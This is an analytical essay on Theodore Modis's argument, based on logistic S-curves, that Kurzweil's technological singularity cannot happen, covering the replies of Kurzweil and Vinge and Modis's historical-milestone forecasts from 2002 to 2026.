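# Theodore Modis's logistic-curve argument that the singularity cannot happen

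## Modis, Kurzweil and two kinds of growth curve

Theodore Modis is a physicist and business forecaster who has spent two decades arguing against the technological singularity. The term covers several related ideas about a future break in history, after which technology changes too fast, or becomes too intelligent, for human life to go on as before. The best-known version comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the break around 2045 and bases his argument on exponential trends. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) replied that nothing in the real world keeps growing exponentially, and that every exponential trend is the early part of an S-shaped curve that later levels off.

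Modis earned his doctorate in high-energy physics at Columbia University and worked on particle physics at CERN. He then moved to the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, where he led a group of management consultants for more than ten years. He later founded Growth Dynamics, a Swiss strategic forecasting and consulting firm. He specializes in fitting S-curves to things that grow in competition with one another, such as products, technologies and energy sources.

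### What Kurzweil forecast

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed." He predicted that supercomputers would have enough raw power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer by about 2020. Good software models of the mind would arrive in the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, computers would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge could no longer tell their intelligence from a person's. People would then merge with the machines, partly through nanobots, robots small enough to work inside the brain's capillaries.

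Kurzweil arrived at the 2040s by comparing the computing power of human brains and machines. In a 2006 article in *The Futurist*, which follows Patrick Tucker's introduction, *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, he put one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and all human brains together at about 10^26. Human capacity hardly changes while machine capacity grows exponentially, so he expected machines to be far ahead by the mid-2040s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with what they have built.

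He also made a broader claim about the pace of invention. By his models the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade. On that reckoning the whole twentieth century achieved about 20 years' worth of progress at the speed of the year 2000. The next 20 years' worth would take until 2014, and the 20 after that only seven more years. The twenty-first century as a whole would see something like 20,000 years of progress. (A rate that doubles smoothly every ten years gives nearer 15,000, which is the same order of magnitude.)

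Kurzweil calls his underlying thesis the law of accelerating returns. He stated it most compactly in a reply published with Modis's chapter. On the most basic measures, he wrote, the capacity and price-performance of information technologies rise exponentially, and the rise continues through one paradigm after another. A paradigm here is one way of doing a job, such as making computers faster by shrinking the transistors on a chip. Price-performance is what a fixed sum of money buys, such as calculations per second per dollar, adjusted for inflation. Progress within each paradigm follows an S-curve and levels off. Engineers then switch to another paradigm, as they did from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and the overall measure keeps rising.

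Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, expected growth to continue because of positive feedback. People use the better methods from one stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster. In the 2005 book he added a second loop, in which more people invest in improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. A handful of projects in the 1940s had become an industry with revenue above a trillion dollars a year. He therefore thought the growth rate of information technologies was itself rising, a pattern he called double exponential growth.

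Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns concerns information technologies and allows for any single technology to stall. He also expected growth to slow once intelligent machines were using the matter and energy within reach as well as possible for computing, but he placed that limit far beyond the singularity.

### Two senses of "singularity"

Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point at which a quantity passes every finite limit. The standard example is 1/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks toward zero. Exponential growth has no such point, because a quantity that keeps doubling is still finite on any given date. Kurzweil knew this and wrote that growth rates would stay finite, though so extreme that history would appear to tear. His singularity therefore depends on how steep the curve looks to the people living through it, particularly those who have not merged with machines.

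Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, instead used "singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of intelligence greater than human. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four possible routes: computers that are superhumanly intelligent by themselves, large networks that become so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not count fast progress alone as a singularity, because without superhuman minds, he thought, people would get only "a glut of technical riches."

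A ceiling on growth would affect the two senses of the singularity differently. Kurzweil's version requires steep growth to continue into the 2040s. Vinge's requires only that technology cross one threshold, so it could still happen if growth leveled off above that threshold. Modis argued against Kurzweil's version and limited his main claim to the twenty-first century.

### How Modis came to write against it

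In 2005 Modis and four other members of the editorial board of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* took on a review of Kurzweil's book. He already knew the subject. Ten years earlier he had believed he was the first to notice it, but then found that a growing number of enthusiasts had noticed it too. He kept away from them because he thought they sounded unscientific, and published his own work in 2002 and 2003. The makers of the BBC science series *Horizon*, who looked into making a programme on the subject, found even his work "too speculative."

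Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Kurzweil opened his book with charts of major events in cosmic, biological and human history to show that change has been speeding up since the Big Bang. Modis had collected the lists of events behind several of those charts, and Kurzweil credited him with sorting them into 28 milestones.

In a rude review, *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) called the work of Kurzweil and his followers "para-science", which became "pseudo-science" in the 2012 chapter. He admitted that he had given up reading Kurzweil's book around page 150, though he did discuss the passage near the end where Kurzweil takes up S-curves. But he also made a good technical complaint. Kurzweil criticises forecasters who extend a straight line through past data on ordinary graph paper. He himself extends a straight line on logarithmic paper, where each step up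 the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so that an exponential trend looks straight. Modis saw no difference between the two habits, and argued that a forecaster needs a law of growth that gives some reason for the pattern to continue.

Springer later commissioned a chapter from Modis for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection edited by Amnon Eden and three others. *There Will Be No Singularity*, his earlier post on the project's blog, argues that every real process that looks exponential is part of an S-curve, which he considered his simplest and most fundamental argument. Springer printed short replies from Kurzweil and Vinge with the chapter.

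### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period. Kurzweil illustrates this with a story about a lake where the lily pads double in number every few days. While they cover less than 1 percent of the water, the owner feels safe and goes on holiday. He returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings were enough, because they multiply the cover by 128.

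The story also illustrates the rival curve. Lily pads cannot cover more than the whole lake, so their growth has to slow as open water runs short. A graph of the area they cover, from start to finish, would rise steeply and then flatten as they fill the lake.

The simplest equation for growth of this kind is the logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

X(t) is the size at time t, and M is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The curve reaches its midpoint, half of M, at time t0. The constant α sets how steeply the curve rises, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

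The equation follows from the rule that the rate of growth is proportional to both the amount already achieved, X, and the amount that remains, M − X. The rate is (α/M) × X × (M − X). Growth is slow when X is near zero or near M, because one of the two amounts is then small, and it is fastest at the midpoint. While X is tiny, M − X is almost equal to M, so the rate is approximately α × X and growth is approximately exponential.

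Modis plotted the two curves together for M = 100, α = 0.1 and a midpoint at t = 50. The matching exponential is 100 × e^(0.1(t − 50)), which grows by about 10.5 percent per period and doubles roughly every seven periods.

| Time t | S-curve | Exponential | Exponential ÷ S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 26.9 | 36.8 | 1.37 |
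| 50 | 50 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 70 | 88.1 | 739 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 99.3 | 14,841 | 149 |

For the first 20 periods the curves differ by 5 percent or less, a gap that errors in real data could easily hide. At the midpoint the exponential is twice as high as the logistic curve. By the end the logistic curve has nearly stopped rising, and the exponential is almost 150 times as high.

Early data are just as poor a guide to the height of the ceiling. A second logistic curve with the same start and the same α, but a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 100, reaches 4.95 at t = 20, against 4.74 for the first. Someone with measurements up to that date and a few percent of error in them could not tell which curve they were on. One can therefore be quite sure that a ceiling exists and have very little idea where it is. Much of the disagreement between Modis and Kurzweil is about where the ceiling lies. Modis tried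 to settle that question with an argument from the "knee," Kurzweil's word for the stage at which an exponential trend begins to look explosive.

### Why forecasters use the S-curve

The logistic curve has long been used outside forecasting. Biologists use it to describe a species multiplying in a limited space. In Modis's example, a few rabbits in a fenced field of grass breed at full speed while food is plentiful. As they fill the field, each finds less to eat, and their number settles at what the grass can support. An epidemic follows a similar curve for a different reason. Each new infection requires an infected person to meet an uninfected one, so the number of new infections depends on how many there are of each. Modis thinks rumours, ideas and the sales of a successful new product spread in the same way.

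J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry brought the logistic curve into the study of technology in 1971 with *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change*, which used it to measure how a new technology spreads through society. Their model tracks the new technology's share of the market. The ratio of that share to the old technology's share grows exponentially throughout the process, although the share itself can never pass 100 percent. Plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, the ratio forms a straight line. If the ratio grows at a continuous rate of α = 0.1 per period, the new technology takes about 44 periods to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market.

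This appeals to forecasters because two numbers determine a straight line, and both can be estimated early. Modis plotted the world's energy sources this way and found that two constants described a century of each source's history quite well. The forecasts were less successful. His graph from the 1980s showed natural gas steadily taking over from oil while coal declined, but twenty years later coal had held on at the expense of gas.

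Market shares are also the easy case, because forecasters know the ceiling beforehand. The number of transistors on a chip and the size of an economy have no known ceiling, so the forecaster has to estimate M from the data or argue for it on other grounds. M also has to stay constant. The rabbit population levels off only as long as nobody moves the fence, and Kurzweil's law amounts to the claim that inventors keep raising the ceiling in computing. Modis accepts that one S-curve often follows another, but he holds that the series traces a larger S-curve with its own ceiling.

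Modis and Kurzweil both accept that the growth must end some day, but they disagree about how far along the larger curve the world already is. Kurzweil saw the great turning points of history coming ever closer together, while Modis has forecast since 2002 that they will become rarer. They also disagree about whether the trends that matter are levelling off, and about which trends those are. Modis counted economic output and the number of Internet users among his evidence, while Kurzweil accepted only basic measures of information technology. Vinge had suggested another test in 1993. He wrote that if the brain proved far more complex than most experts believed, there might never be a singularity, and the curves for hardware performance would begin to flatten in the early 2000s.

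## Modis's 2012 case and the replies of Kurzweil and Vinge

Kurzweil already accepted a distant limit, so Modis had to show that the limit is close. He tried to do this by using Kurzweil's own idea of the knee against him.

### The argument from the knee

An exponential curve has no knee. In his 2006 review Modis drew the same exponential on four different vertical scales, and the apparent take-off moved from time 70 to time 7. An S-curve has fixed reference points, its midpoint and its ceiling, so he asked how far up an S-curve a trend could be while people still mistook it for an exponential about to explode.

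The upper limit follows from algebra. If p is the penetration and M is the ceiling, the S-curve's level is p × M, and the exponential that matches its early part is at M × p/(1 − p). The exponential therefore exceeds the S-curve by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's level. At a penetration of 13 percent the gap is 15 percent, and Modis thought most readers would agree that nobody could confuse the two curves beyond that point. A trend that still looks exponential has thus covered at most about 13 percent of the distance to its ceiling, which is at least seven times its present level.

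| Penetration | Gap between exponential and S-curve | Ceiling ÷ present level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 7% | 7.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Modis's own table starts at 10 percent; the first three rows here come from the same formula. His separate reason for ignoring low penetrations was that a process that has achieved less than a tenth of its final growth "cannot possibly have a serious impact on society." He compared it to a tree seedling, which a rabbit can still eat. He then looked for the knee in three real cases (US oil production, transistors per chip and world population) and found it between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling. At 7 percent, the ceiling is 14 times as high as the knee, and he concluded that growth of that size would "fall short of becoming alarming."

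This is a bold claim, because a trend with only a factor of 14 left to grow would soon level off. On a logistic curve, a quantity that started out doubling every two years takes about 14 years to go from 7 to 90 percent of its ceiling. Such a trend, if it was at its knee in 2012, would be close to its ceiling by 2026.

The upper limit is sound, but it only guarantees that plenty of growth remains. Only the lower limit counts against Kurzweil, and the seedling analogy supports it weakly. A rabbit can eat a seedling because the plant is a few centimetres tall, whatever height the tree will later reach. A redwood that will grow to 100 metres is safe from rabbits at 5 percent of that height. Similarly, a technology can transform a society at 1 percent of its ceiling if it is already powerful enough at that level.

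The three cases are also less firm than they look, because Modis chose the dates of the knees himself. In 2006 he put the oil knee at 10 percent of the ceiling. For world population he preferred a knee in 1950, at 28 percent, and mentioned a 17th-century alternative at 8 percent, but in 2012 he used only the 8 percent figure. His figure for transistors rose from 3 percent to about 12 percent as Gordon Moore, who had first described the trend, lowered the number of further chip generations he expected. The earlier range of 3 to 28 percent put the ceiling at most about 30 times higher than the knee, which Modis rounded up to 100.

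### The ceilings for oil and population

Modis's clearest example was US oil production. He fitted an exponential and an S-curve to cumulative production, the total pumped since 1859. The two curves describe the data about equally well up to 1951, when the S-curve had reached about 20 percent of its ceiling. After that the exponential runs too high. Modis placed the knee in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses in personal transport. His chart extends the S-curve to 2050.

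Cumulative US oil production has since passed the top of that chart. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, put it at 239 billion barrels by 2021. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) recorded another 18.9 billion from 2022 to 2025, bringing the total to about 258 billion. The S-curve should have been almost flat by then, but output reached a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026).

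Annual American oil output fell from 3.5 billion barrels in 1970 to 1.8 billion in 2008, then climbed past the old peak within ten years because companies adopted new extraction methods. Deming, a geophysicist, was writing about M. King Hubbert, who in 1956 had used a single bell-shaped curve of annual output to predict an American peak between 1965 and 1970. (Annual output traces a bell when the cumulative total traces an S-curve.) Hubbert's own examples already included a warning. Oil output in Illinois had peaked twice, the second time about four times as high as the first, because prospectors began using the seismograph in 1937. Deming's article is partly an attack on Hubbert's politics, but the production figures do not depend on that attack.

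Modis's factor of 14 has held up fairly well so far. Seven percent of 250 billion barrels is 17.5 billion, and 258 billion is just under 15 times that. (If his fitted ceiling was well below the top of the chart, the multiple is larger.) His mistake was to expect growth to be nearly over. Modis (2019), in *Forecasting energy needs with logistics*, later accounted for the boom by forecasting fracked oil separately. In that forecast, fracked oil runs out by mid-century while traditional production continues its slow decline. That may turn out to be right, but nobody could have predicted the fracking curve from the original one.

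Modis knew how uncertain a fitted ceiling is. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the errors by running some 35,000 fits on simulated data. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reported that if the data cover about half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the fitted ceiling is accurate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence. He also warned that every fitting program tends to underestimate the ceiling. He tried to correct for this by keeping the highest result from several fits, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low ten years later. He estimated that the data cover only 7 to 13 percent of the curve at the knee.

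Modis fitted two S-curves to world population and got very different ceilings. The curve fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 follows the data closely and levels off at around 9 billion people. The curve fitted to the years 0 to 2000, using 50-year steps that hide the recent slowdown, gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion by the year 2700, nearly 200 times as high. That ceiling has an error of up to 75 percent, so the low end of its range is still more than 400 billion.

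Modis described the longer curve as 23 percent complete, but that must be a slip, because the 6 billion people alive in 2000 are about 0.3 percent of 1.75 trillion. The correct figure is hard to reconcile with his rule about seedlings, which says that growth begins to matter at 10 percent. If the longer curve is correct, population is still far below that level, yet Modis lists overpopulation among the threats that society has had to bring under control.

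So forecasters can learn almost nothing about a curve's ceiling from a curve that has not visibly bent, and they have to look for the limit elsewhere, in the size of the field or the number of possible customers. Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists at Georgetown University, make a related criticism in *Making AI Inevitable*. They accept logistic curves for anything with a built-in maximum, such as a share of the population, but object that for history on the largest scale, "the model assumes what it tries to explain." They think Kurzweil's exponential deserves the same scrutiny.

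### Curves made of smaller curves

Modis thought his two population forecasts were compatible, because the 20th-century curve could be one step in a longer series. Cesare Marchetti, another forecaster who worked with S-curves, had calculated from resources, energy, housing and the environment that the Earth could support about a trillion people. Modis was sure that if no law of nature rules out such a number, people will eventually reach it, slowly and without catastrophe.

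That is a large concession, because if a second S-curve can start where the first one stops and raise the ceiling a hundredfold, finding the first ceiling does little to establish where growth will finally end. Kurzweil's argument about computing depends on this kind of succession.

Modis answered in the 2011 post on the book project's blog that successive S-curves have slow periods between them, during which things "regroup and reorganize themselves." His other answer, from his 2007 article, was that the growth rate rises and falls like a wave even in the smoothest possible handover, when the new process is 3 percent complete as the old one reaches about 90 percent.

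The other answer is the envelope curve, the larger S-curve that such a series traces. For example, the stable chemical elements were discovered in four phases over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In Modis's model, the small curves are longest and tallest around the middle of the envelope and become shorter and smaller towards either end. The length of a product's life is therefore a clue to where its technology is on the envelope. If a labourer loading computers onto trucks notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to, the technology behind them is about 87 percent exhausted, according to Modis's table.

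Kurzweil also expects life cycles to shorten, but for the opposite reason. Modis attributes the shortening to growth nearing its ceiling, whereas in Kurzweil's theory each new approach arrives sooner than the last because progress is speeding up. Shorter life cycles therefore cannot decide between the two theories, but measuring how much each new generation of computers adds could. Near a ceiling, each generation should add less than the one before, while under Kurzweil's law it should add more.

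This part of the chapter annoyed Kurzweil. He wrote that he had made the point about S-curves himself in five sections of his book, and that Modis was attacking a "straw man." The complaint is only half fair, because Modis reports twice that Kurzweil accepts S-curves and an eventual limit. But Modis argues mostly from single technologies, and Kurzweil had never claimed that those would keep growing.

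Kurzweil also objected to what Modis had measured. The number of people online has to level off because the number of people is limited, so he suggested bits, or bits per dollar, as a basic measure of communication. Transistors per chip belong to a single paradigm, so for computing he used price-performance. By his account, price-performance had risen exponentially for well over a century, through five paradigms, and was still speeding up in 2008, where his graph ended. He said a sixth paradigm, three-dimensional chips, was already under way. The slow periods that Modis expected between S-curves do not appear on the graph, but a few slow years would be hard to see on a logarithmic graph covering a century.

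Modis had criticised this measure six years earlier because calculations per second per dollar combine two trends, faster processors and falling prices. He thought each was following its own S-curve, and that dividing one by the other produced the faster-than-exponential growth that impressed Kurzweil. A forecaster should therefore fit the two curves separately and then divide. This point was reasonable and more relevant to Kurzweil's thesis than most of the 2012 examples, but Modis left it out of the chapter.

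Kurzweil called the envelope irrelevant. He had calculated a physical limit on computing from the least matter and energy needed to process, store or send one bit. He found room for a "trillions fold" improvement, about as much as computing had achieved since it began. A trillionfold improvement is 40 doublings, which at one a year would last into the early 2050s, beyond Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

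Physics limits how far computing can go, but computing may never reach that limit. The planet may have room for Marchetti's trillion people, yet population growth has slowed at less than 1 percent of that number. Modis attributes this mainly to rising living standards, which give people things they would rather do than have children. Computing could likewise stall far below its physical limit if engineers run out of affordable ideas or buyers lose interest. Neither man had a way to calculate where it would stall.

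### Whether society applies the brakes

Modis next argues that societies restrain dangerous trends without anyone planning it. Deaths from car accidents in the United States grew exponentially at first, then levelled off in the mid-1920s at about 24 a year per 100,000 people. They stayed near that figure for some sixty years, while the number of cars, the speed limits and the safety laws all changed. Modis believes that Americans tolerated a certain level of deaths and reacted whenever the rate moved away from it. The campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in the 1960s, near a peak in the death rate, and Modis thinks somebody else would have raised the alarm if Nader had not.

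AIDS is his best example, because he made the forecast in advance. Using data up to 1988, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of American deaths. It levelled off at about that share in 1995, then declined as effective drugs arrived. His third example is nuclear power, which in the 1970s gained market share much faster than coal, oil or gas had. Opposition from environmentalists slowed it to a more usual pace. Modis suspects they were reacting to how fast it was growing, and he compares them to puppets moved by deeper forces.

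Kurzweil dismissed Modis's examples in a sentence or two, saying that car accidents, AIDS and nuclear power are not information technologies and so have nothing to do with his thesis. This is true of the law of accelerating returns, but it does not quite answer Modis, because if societies restrain whatever threatens them, they might restrain computing as well.

The weakness is in the mechanism. Modis credits the levelling-off of AIDS to "subconscious collective concern," yet an epidemic also slows when the people most exposed to it have already caught it. If Nader, a possible replacement for him, or a lucky invention would all count as society regulating itself, it is hard to think of an outcome that would count against the idea. Road deaths did fall after 1980, which looks like a departure from the tolerated level. Modis explains that travellers were switching to aeroplanes, and ends his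 chart there. His cases also involve things that people fear or want less of, whereas people have been happy to buy faster computers.

### Machine intelligence and Vinge's threshold

Modis expected buyers to lose interest in more computing power eventually. Kurzweil had forecast an ultimate computing power of at least 10^50 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second. Modis thought this too high by a factor of at least 10^25, mostly because nobody would want so much. He wrote that drivers no longer ask for faster cars and that nobody needs a thinner pocket calculator. In 2006 he had reached a similar ceiling by a different method, taking Kurzweil's projection for 2045 and allowing less than a hundredfold growth after it.

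He also doubted that fast thinking would achieve much. The most intelligent people are not usually the richest, happiest or most powerful. Humans also have a bodily intelligence, which lets them grow, heal and reproduce, and which science barely understands. To learn how it works, machines would have to study us, and for that they would need bodies they could build and maintain. But Modis argued that they would already need that knowledge to build such bodies. If people supplied it instead, they would build in safeguards.

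Much of this is unconvincing. A machine does not need a body that heals itself to do research if it can use instruments and get help from people. The comparison between clever and less clever people covers only the narrow range of human ability. Modis mentions a much wider gap, between humans and the monkeys they put under microscopes, where the difference in intelligence has plainly mattered a great deal.

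Kurzweil replied that he had never equated intelligence with speed. About a hundred pages of his book deal with software, and he considers fast hardware necessary but insufficient. His main argument, which Modis had not mentioned, was that researchers were learning how the brain works and could copy its methods. Kurzweil also quoted a calculation by Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimization. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, an improvement of some 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The example shows that a ceiling on hardware would not by itself stop computers from becoming more capable, but it is one well-chosen problem, and progress in linear programming does not prove progress towards a mind.

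Vinge's reply was short and friendly. He admired the chapter's cosmic scope and admitted that on that scale he had only "intuition and hope". He defined the singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so he asked what level of computing and software that would require and whether progress would reach it. He saw good progress in almost every line of research. He thought that, barring a catastrophe such as nuclear war, a future without a singularity might be the strangest outcome of all.

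He did not estimate the level required, but his question exposes the largest gap in Modis's case, which is that Modis never tried to show that growth would stop short of that level. Modis's own numbers suggest that it would not. Dividing Kurzweil's 10^50 by 10^25 still leaves as much as 10^25 operations per second. Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain was 10^16, so the ceiling Modis proposed would allow a computer with the raw power of a billion brains.

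## Modis's forecasts of historical turning points, 2002 to 2026

Modis could not reliably locate the ceiling by studying single trends. Before Kurzweil's book appeared, he had also asked whether the great turning points of history are becoming rarer, which would mean that change is slowing down whatever happens to oil or computer chips. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) dated the turning points from the Big Bang to the Internet and forecast when the next ones would come. He has returned to the forecast four times since, and in 2025 he changed it to count AI as a turning point.

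### How he made the forecast

Modis started from 13 lists of major events. They included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which fits the history of the universe into one year, and timelines from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The Nobel prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer sent him another. Apart from Sagan's, these lists neglected the twentieth century, so Modis compiled the thirteenth himself.

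The lists contained 302 events in total. Modis sorted them by date into time buckets that were wider for earlier periods, choosing the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster of events. He took the peak of each cluster as a canonical milestone, which gave him 28. He dated the last one, which combined the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome, to 1995.

Next he needed a figure for how much change each milestone brought. He reasoned that a turning point is more important if it changes more, or if more time passes before the next one:

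importance = change × time to the next milestone

Modis then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, which makes the change each one brings proportional to 1 divided by the gap that follows it. For example, about 50 years separate the cluster around modern physics, cars and aeroplanes from the cluster around DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and another 45 separate that second cluster from the Internet. In his units, the first cluster brought a change of 1/50, or 0.020, and the second 1/45, or 0.022. Modis calls this quantity complexity, but he measured only dates, so his forecast of falling complexity is a forecast of longer gaps between milestones.

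Modis plotted the 27 values by milestone number because the recent ones are too crowded on an ordinary calendar for any simple curve. He then fitted them with an exponential curve and with the symmetrical bell curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic curve.

### What the two fits predicted

Both the logistic and the exponential curve fitted the data. Modis compared them by chi-square, which divides each data point's distance from the curve by the point's estimated error, squares the results and adds them up. A good fit has a chi-square close to its degrees of freedom, the number of data points minus the number of constants fitted. The logistic fit had a chi-square of 20.2 with 24 degrees of freedom, and the exponential fit had 28.3 with 25.

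Modis gave confidence levels of 70 percent for the logistic fit and 30 percent for the exponential. The second figure means that if the exponential were the true curve, random errors would produce a fit at least as poor as the one he found about 30 percent of the time, so the data did not rule out the exponential. Neither figure is the probability that the curve is right.

The logistic and exponential curves differ mainly at the end, where the data were weakest. This weakens the case for the logistic curve, although a drop of 8 in chi-square for one extra constant would normally be good evidence for it. The fitted exponential puts 29 years between the mid-century cluster and the Internet, and the logistic curve puts 42, while the actual gap is 45. The preference for the logistic curve therefore depends heavily on this one gap. Where a recent milestone was based on only one entry, Modis had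 no spread of dates from which to estimate an error, so he assigned an average one. In his 2012 chapter, he called the better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments".

He relied more on what each curve implied for the future.

| Gap | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| From the Internet to the next milestone | 13.4 years | 38 years |
| Second gap | 6.3 years | 45 years |
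| Third gap | 3.0 years | 69 years |
| Fourth gap | 1.4 years | 124 years |
| Fifth gap | 0.7 years | 245 years |
| All future gaps added together | about 25 years | no limit |

This curve is exponential per milestone, not per year. Each gap between milestones is about 0.47 times the one before, so all the gaps add up to 13.4/(1 − 0.47), or about 25 years, and infinitely many milestones would arrive by a fixed date. Modis counted from 2000 and wrote that people still alive in 2026 would have seen "all the change that can ever take place".

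Modis thought the exponential's forecast was absurd and kept the logistic curve, which put the fastest change around 1990. Because the logistic curve's rate of change is symmetrical around its peak, he also concluded that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years to run. The absurd forecast is a good reason to reject the exponential, but it does not show that the logistic curve is right. The gaps between turning points could also stop shrinking and stay about the same length, and Modis did not fit a curve for that case.

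### From 2038 to 2052

Modis's first forecast, in 2002, contained a small error. He predicted a gap of 38 years between the Internet milestone of 1995 and the next one, but he counted from 2000 and got 2038. In 2012 he counted from 1995 and got 2033, without changing the fit.

| Forecast | Next milestone | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, logistic | 2038 | 2083 | 2152 |
| 2012, logistic | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 |
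| 2012, exponential | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 |
| 2025, all events | 2052 | 2092 | 2163 |
| 2025, major events only | 2050 | 2085 | 2142 |

Modis (2020) updated his forecasts in a paper that reused the title *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He pointed out that an exponential trend would by then have produced three new milestones, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. He still expected the next one around 2033, and thought it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

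This was a success for Modis's forecast over the exponential one. It is weaker evidence about Kurzweil's singularity, which rests on trends in computing. Modis had warned in 2012 that his method could easily misdate such an event by more than 20 years.

After ChatGPT's release, Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet or the printing press. He acknowledged that it had come ten years early, since he had expected it around 2033 in a cluster with bioengineering and nanotechnology. He made AI a milestone of its own and moved bioengineering and nanotechnology to the next one, along with neuroscience and quantum computing. He could have avoided admitting that AI came early by treating it as the first part of the original cluster.

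For the new study, Modis also rebuilt the data set, limiting it to human history from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago because earlier milestones hardly affect where the curve peaks. He reduced 128 events to 14 canonical milestones. Three of the four main lists of events, including his own, came from the 2002 study. ChatGPT supplied the fourth, which he checked and edited. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions. Fitting the curve to all 128 events put the next milestone in 2052, and fitting it to the 56 events that appear at least twice put it in 2050.

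Modis (2026) presented the second of these fits again, more cautiously and for a wider audience, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. He now writes that whether the acceleration will continue, level off or turn into a decline "remains an open question".

### Whether the gaps have begun to lengthen

By Modis's dating, AI arrived 28 years after the Internet, ten years sooner than the logistic forecast and nearly fifteen years later than the exponential one. The logistic forecast was closer, but the 2002 curve allowed no gap shorter than 37.6 years, which corresponds to the maximum change per milestone at the top of the bell. Modis therefore needed a taller bell with a later peak. In 2002 the peak lay about ten years in the past. In the 2025 fit to the major events, it falls between the Internet and AI, at roughly 2015, again about ten years in the past.

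The dates in the 2026 paper give the following gaps:

| From | To | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | Industrial Revolution | 287 |
| Industrial Revolution | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | Internet, genome sequencing | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | AI | 28 |

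In these dates, no gap between turning points is longer than the one before it. When the dates are averaged over all 128 events, the last four gaps shrink from 127 years to 55, 44 and 28. Modis correctly notes that the gaps are shrinking more slowly than before, but he forecasts that they will grow, and they have not yet done so. Between the domestication of fire and modern physics, each gap was on average about 0.4 times the one before, compared with about 0.65 over the last three steps.

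The fit uses only 13 points because nobody can calculate AI's own value until the next milestone arrives. The curve peaks at milestone 13.71, so all the points are on its rising side, and the decline comes from the choice of a symmetrical curve. Modis reports a very good fit, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match), but this time he did not report an exponential fit for comparison.

### Objections to the milestones

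Most critics begin with the choice of events. Andrey Korotayev, who models long-run trends in history, reanalysed Modis's list in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis* and had "lots of complaints" about how Modis selected, described and dated the milestones. For instance, a popular version of the list dated the invention of agriculture to 19,200 years ago, while the academic version dated it to 11,000 years ago. Modis acknowledged such weaknesses in 2012. He said that Boyer's list had arrived without dates, so he had added them himself, and that another list was a biology professor's class assignment posted on the Internet.

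Only the milestones since the Renaissance affect the forecast much, so errors in earlier ones matter little. A single choice about those recent centuries can move the result by decades. Modis once tested his approach on 13 events from a book by Richard Coren, and the peak came out around 1860 instead of 1990. He called the agreement "exceptionally good" but added that it must be fortuitous.

The assumption of equal importance is harder to defend. In 2002 Modis argued that among the very biggest events, differences in importance are small compared with the average importance. In 2026 he added that every milestone on the list had reshaped later human development. That may make them all important, but it does not show that AI and the invention of zero are equally important. If AI turns out to matter ten times as much as the Internet, the method can reflect that only through the date of the next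 milestone.

The formula also makes each milestone's value depend on when the next one occurs. Modis says that AI's early arrival raised the complexity of the Internet milestone. Shortening the gap from 38 years to 28 raises the value by more than a third, although nothing about the Internet in 1995 has changed.

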